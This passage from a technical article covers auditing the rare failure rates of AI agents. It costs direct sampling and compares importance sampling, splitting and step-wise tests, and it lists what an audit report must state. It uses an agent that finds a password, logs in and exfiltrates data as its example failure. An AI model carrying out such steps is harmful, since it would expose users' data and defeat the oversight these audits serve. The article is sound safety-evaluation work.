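**Accepting a higher threshold.** The $150 plan is as reliable as the $1,498 one, but it supports a claim that is ten times weaker. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs, five times the original limit, would pass the $150 audit 22% of the time. The company can make up for the weaker claim by giving the agent a tenth of the planned work, though that may defeat the purpose of deploying it.

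**Stopping at the first failure.** A single failure settles a zero-failure test, so stopping there loses no confidence. An agent with a failure rate of 0.001 would then cost about $50 to reject, and one exactly at the threshold would cost about $475 on average. A clean audit still costs the full $1,498. However, the auditor gives up any useful estimate of the rate. If the first failure comes at run 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.0025%, which is below the threshold, to 0.37%. That is too wide for the developer to learn whether the agent is slightly or drastically too unsafe.

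**Using a rare-event method.** Recent methods adapt importance sampling and splitting to the random variation in a model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. It then samples from this altered model and weights each answer by how probable it is under the original. It reports that this takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and it estimates rates near 0.0001 from 500 samples. At $0.05 a run, 500 samples cost $25.

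That comparison is weakest at the failure rate that matters here, 0.0001. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per prompt, and at that rate 10,000 samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the method estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, whereas the audit covers a whole workload. With 500 samples for each task, 29,956 runs cover only about 60 tasks. If one task in 1,000 reliably makes the agent misbehave, the overall rate is ten times the threshold, but 94% of the time, a set of 60 tasks would include none like it. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, and they warn against judging deployment from a single prompt. The method is much better suited to an agent that follows the same instruction every time, such as one that processes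 invoices overnight.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event, then applies the same kind of weighting. For the most easily checked events, with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation for training. However, the models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm from the observed weights that the copy covers failure paths it never produced.

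Each token multiplies the weight by another factor, so the weights are less stable in long agent runs. If these factors are independent and typically differ from 1 by 5%, the weights after 1,000 tokens typically vary by a factor of about five. If they differ by 10%, the weights vary by a factor of about 24, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

Splitting avoids these weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers side by side and pause them at set points. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to fail, then copy answers in the sparse groups and drop some in the crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is the combined weight of the answers that fail. It is correct on average for any number of answers and any grouping, but the theory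 behind its error bars holds only as the number of answers grows. The method would also have to copy the state of every file and program the agent has touched if it were applied to an agent.

**Testing the steps separately.** Some failures need several steps in a fixed order, such as finding a password, logging in, copying data and sending it out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that start the agent from a prepared state before each step. If a run can fail only by completing four steps in a row without a retry, the paper's formula requires eight clean tests of each step, a number fixed in advance, to support a threshold of 0.0001 at 95% confidence. That is 32 tests instead of 29,956, and the 32 cost less than $2 in total.

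Nearly all of this saving comes from assumptions that the tests don't check. There must be no other route to the failure, and an agent that has already taken the earlier steps itself must be no more likely to take the next one than an agent the tester placed there. Suppose in one run out of 1,000 the agent enters a state where it takes all four steps. Its failure rate is then ten times the threshold, but it would still pass all 32 tests 97% of the time.

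How the agent retries after a setback also matters a great deal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with four steps, ten clean tests of each and a permitted failure probability of 1% at 97.5% confidence. Those tests cover 169 attempted steps if every setback sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

At the assumed prices, direct sampling is the sensible choice for this audit. A plan that allows one failure costs about $2,370 and gives a good agent a much better chance of passing. The other methods are more useful for finding failures beforehand, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. For a threshold of one in a million, direct sampling would cost about $150,000 and take almost three years in series. The rare-event methods then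 become attractive, despite their weaker guarantees.

### Choosing a method

An auditor should use direct sampling with an exact interval unless there is a specific reason to choose another method. A confidence sequence is better when the auditor wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. A verifier is better when a small network has no known failures. Branch and bound or ε-ProVe shows where the failures are. Splitting and importance sampling are for failure rates too low to estimate by direct sampling in the available computing time, preferably alongside as many direct runs as that time allows.

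In the table, d is the number of inputs that vary, and the growth rates are approximate.

| Method | Access needed | Number of inputs | Meaning of the tolerance parameter | Time and confidence | Time and width | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, exact interval | Outputs | Any | None; the auditor sets n | ln(1/δ) | 1/width² | Stated confidence for every n and p |
| Confidence sequence | Outputs | Any | None | ln(1/δ) | Slightly more than 1/width² | Stated confidence whenever the auditor stops |
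| PROVERO | Outputs | Any | η: gap between the rate that must pass and the rate that must fail | ln(1/δ) | Up to 1/η², much less far from the threshold | Verdict with error probability δ |
| Formal verifier alone | Weights | Few, or many in a small region | None | No δ | No interval | Certain proof or counterexample, or no answer |
| CountingProVe | Weights | Up to 13 in tests | β: each result is multiplied by 2^(−β) | ln(1/δ) | 1/width at best | Stated confidence for each bound |
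| ε-ProVe | Outputs | Up to 22 in tests | ε: shortest side of a box; R: safe share of a "safe" box | ln(1/δ) | 1/(1 − R) per box, and more boxes as ε falls | Confidence that every "safe" box is at least R safe |
| ProbabilityBounds | Weights, and the probability of any box | Up to about 7 | None; the auditor stops when the interval is narrow enough | No δ | (1/width)^(d − 1) | Certain, apart from rounding errors |
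| Multilevel splitting | Outputs and a score; for language models, restarts from partial answers | Thousands, with long chains | N: number of particles | ln(1/δ) | 1/width² | Valid only if the chains are long enough |
| Importance sampling | Outputs and input probabilities; for language models, token probabilities and usually internals | Few, unless Q fits closely | None; the auditor sets n | ln(1/δ) | 1/width² | Correct on average, but the interval ignores unseen failure regions |

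### What a report must state

Published evaluations often lack the details a reader needs to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and score, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the 5% cut-off in 51.9% of cases. The proposed cards would make such gaps visible, but they leave pilot runs and commitments made before the run to separate registration records. A reader also needs those records to check a confidence level.

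Official guidance is still developing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards institute NIST, presents a January 2026 draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. Its companion publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common methods may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, grades each item in a model report as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Audit two is both an agent test and a test of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The international network's guide leaves both kinds of test outside its scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents.

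To check an interval for a failure rate, a reader needs:

- the exact property, and the unit of the rate (per input, per run or per hour)
- the input distribution, how the auditor drew from it, and known differences from real use
- the version of the network and, for a language model, the prompts, tools, temperature and length limits
- the number of runs and the number of failures, as whole numbers
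- the number of different prompts or tasks, the answers collected for each, and any shared templates
- the threshold, the acceptance number and the reason for the threshold
- the confidence level, whether it applies to one bound or two, and how many verdicts share it
- the name of the interval formula, and the value and meaning of any tolerance parameter
- the stopping rule, and when the auditor wrote it down
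- the grader's error rates, with the number of human-labelled outputs behind them
- every other run of the same test, including pilots, abandoned attempts, other seeds and earlier versions
- for a rare-event method, the score or altered distribution, the checks for missed regions, and the result of any direct sampling
- for certain bounds, the probability of the undecided boxes and the treatment of rounding errors.

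If audit two finds no failures, its central statement could read: "We observed 0 failures in 29,956 runs, each on a different task drawn at random from last month's requests. The one-sided exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.01%. We fixed the plan before the first run and made no other runs except a 300-run pilot, which we excluded."
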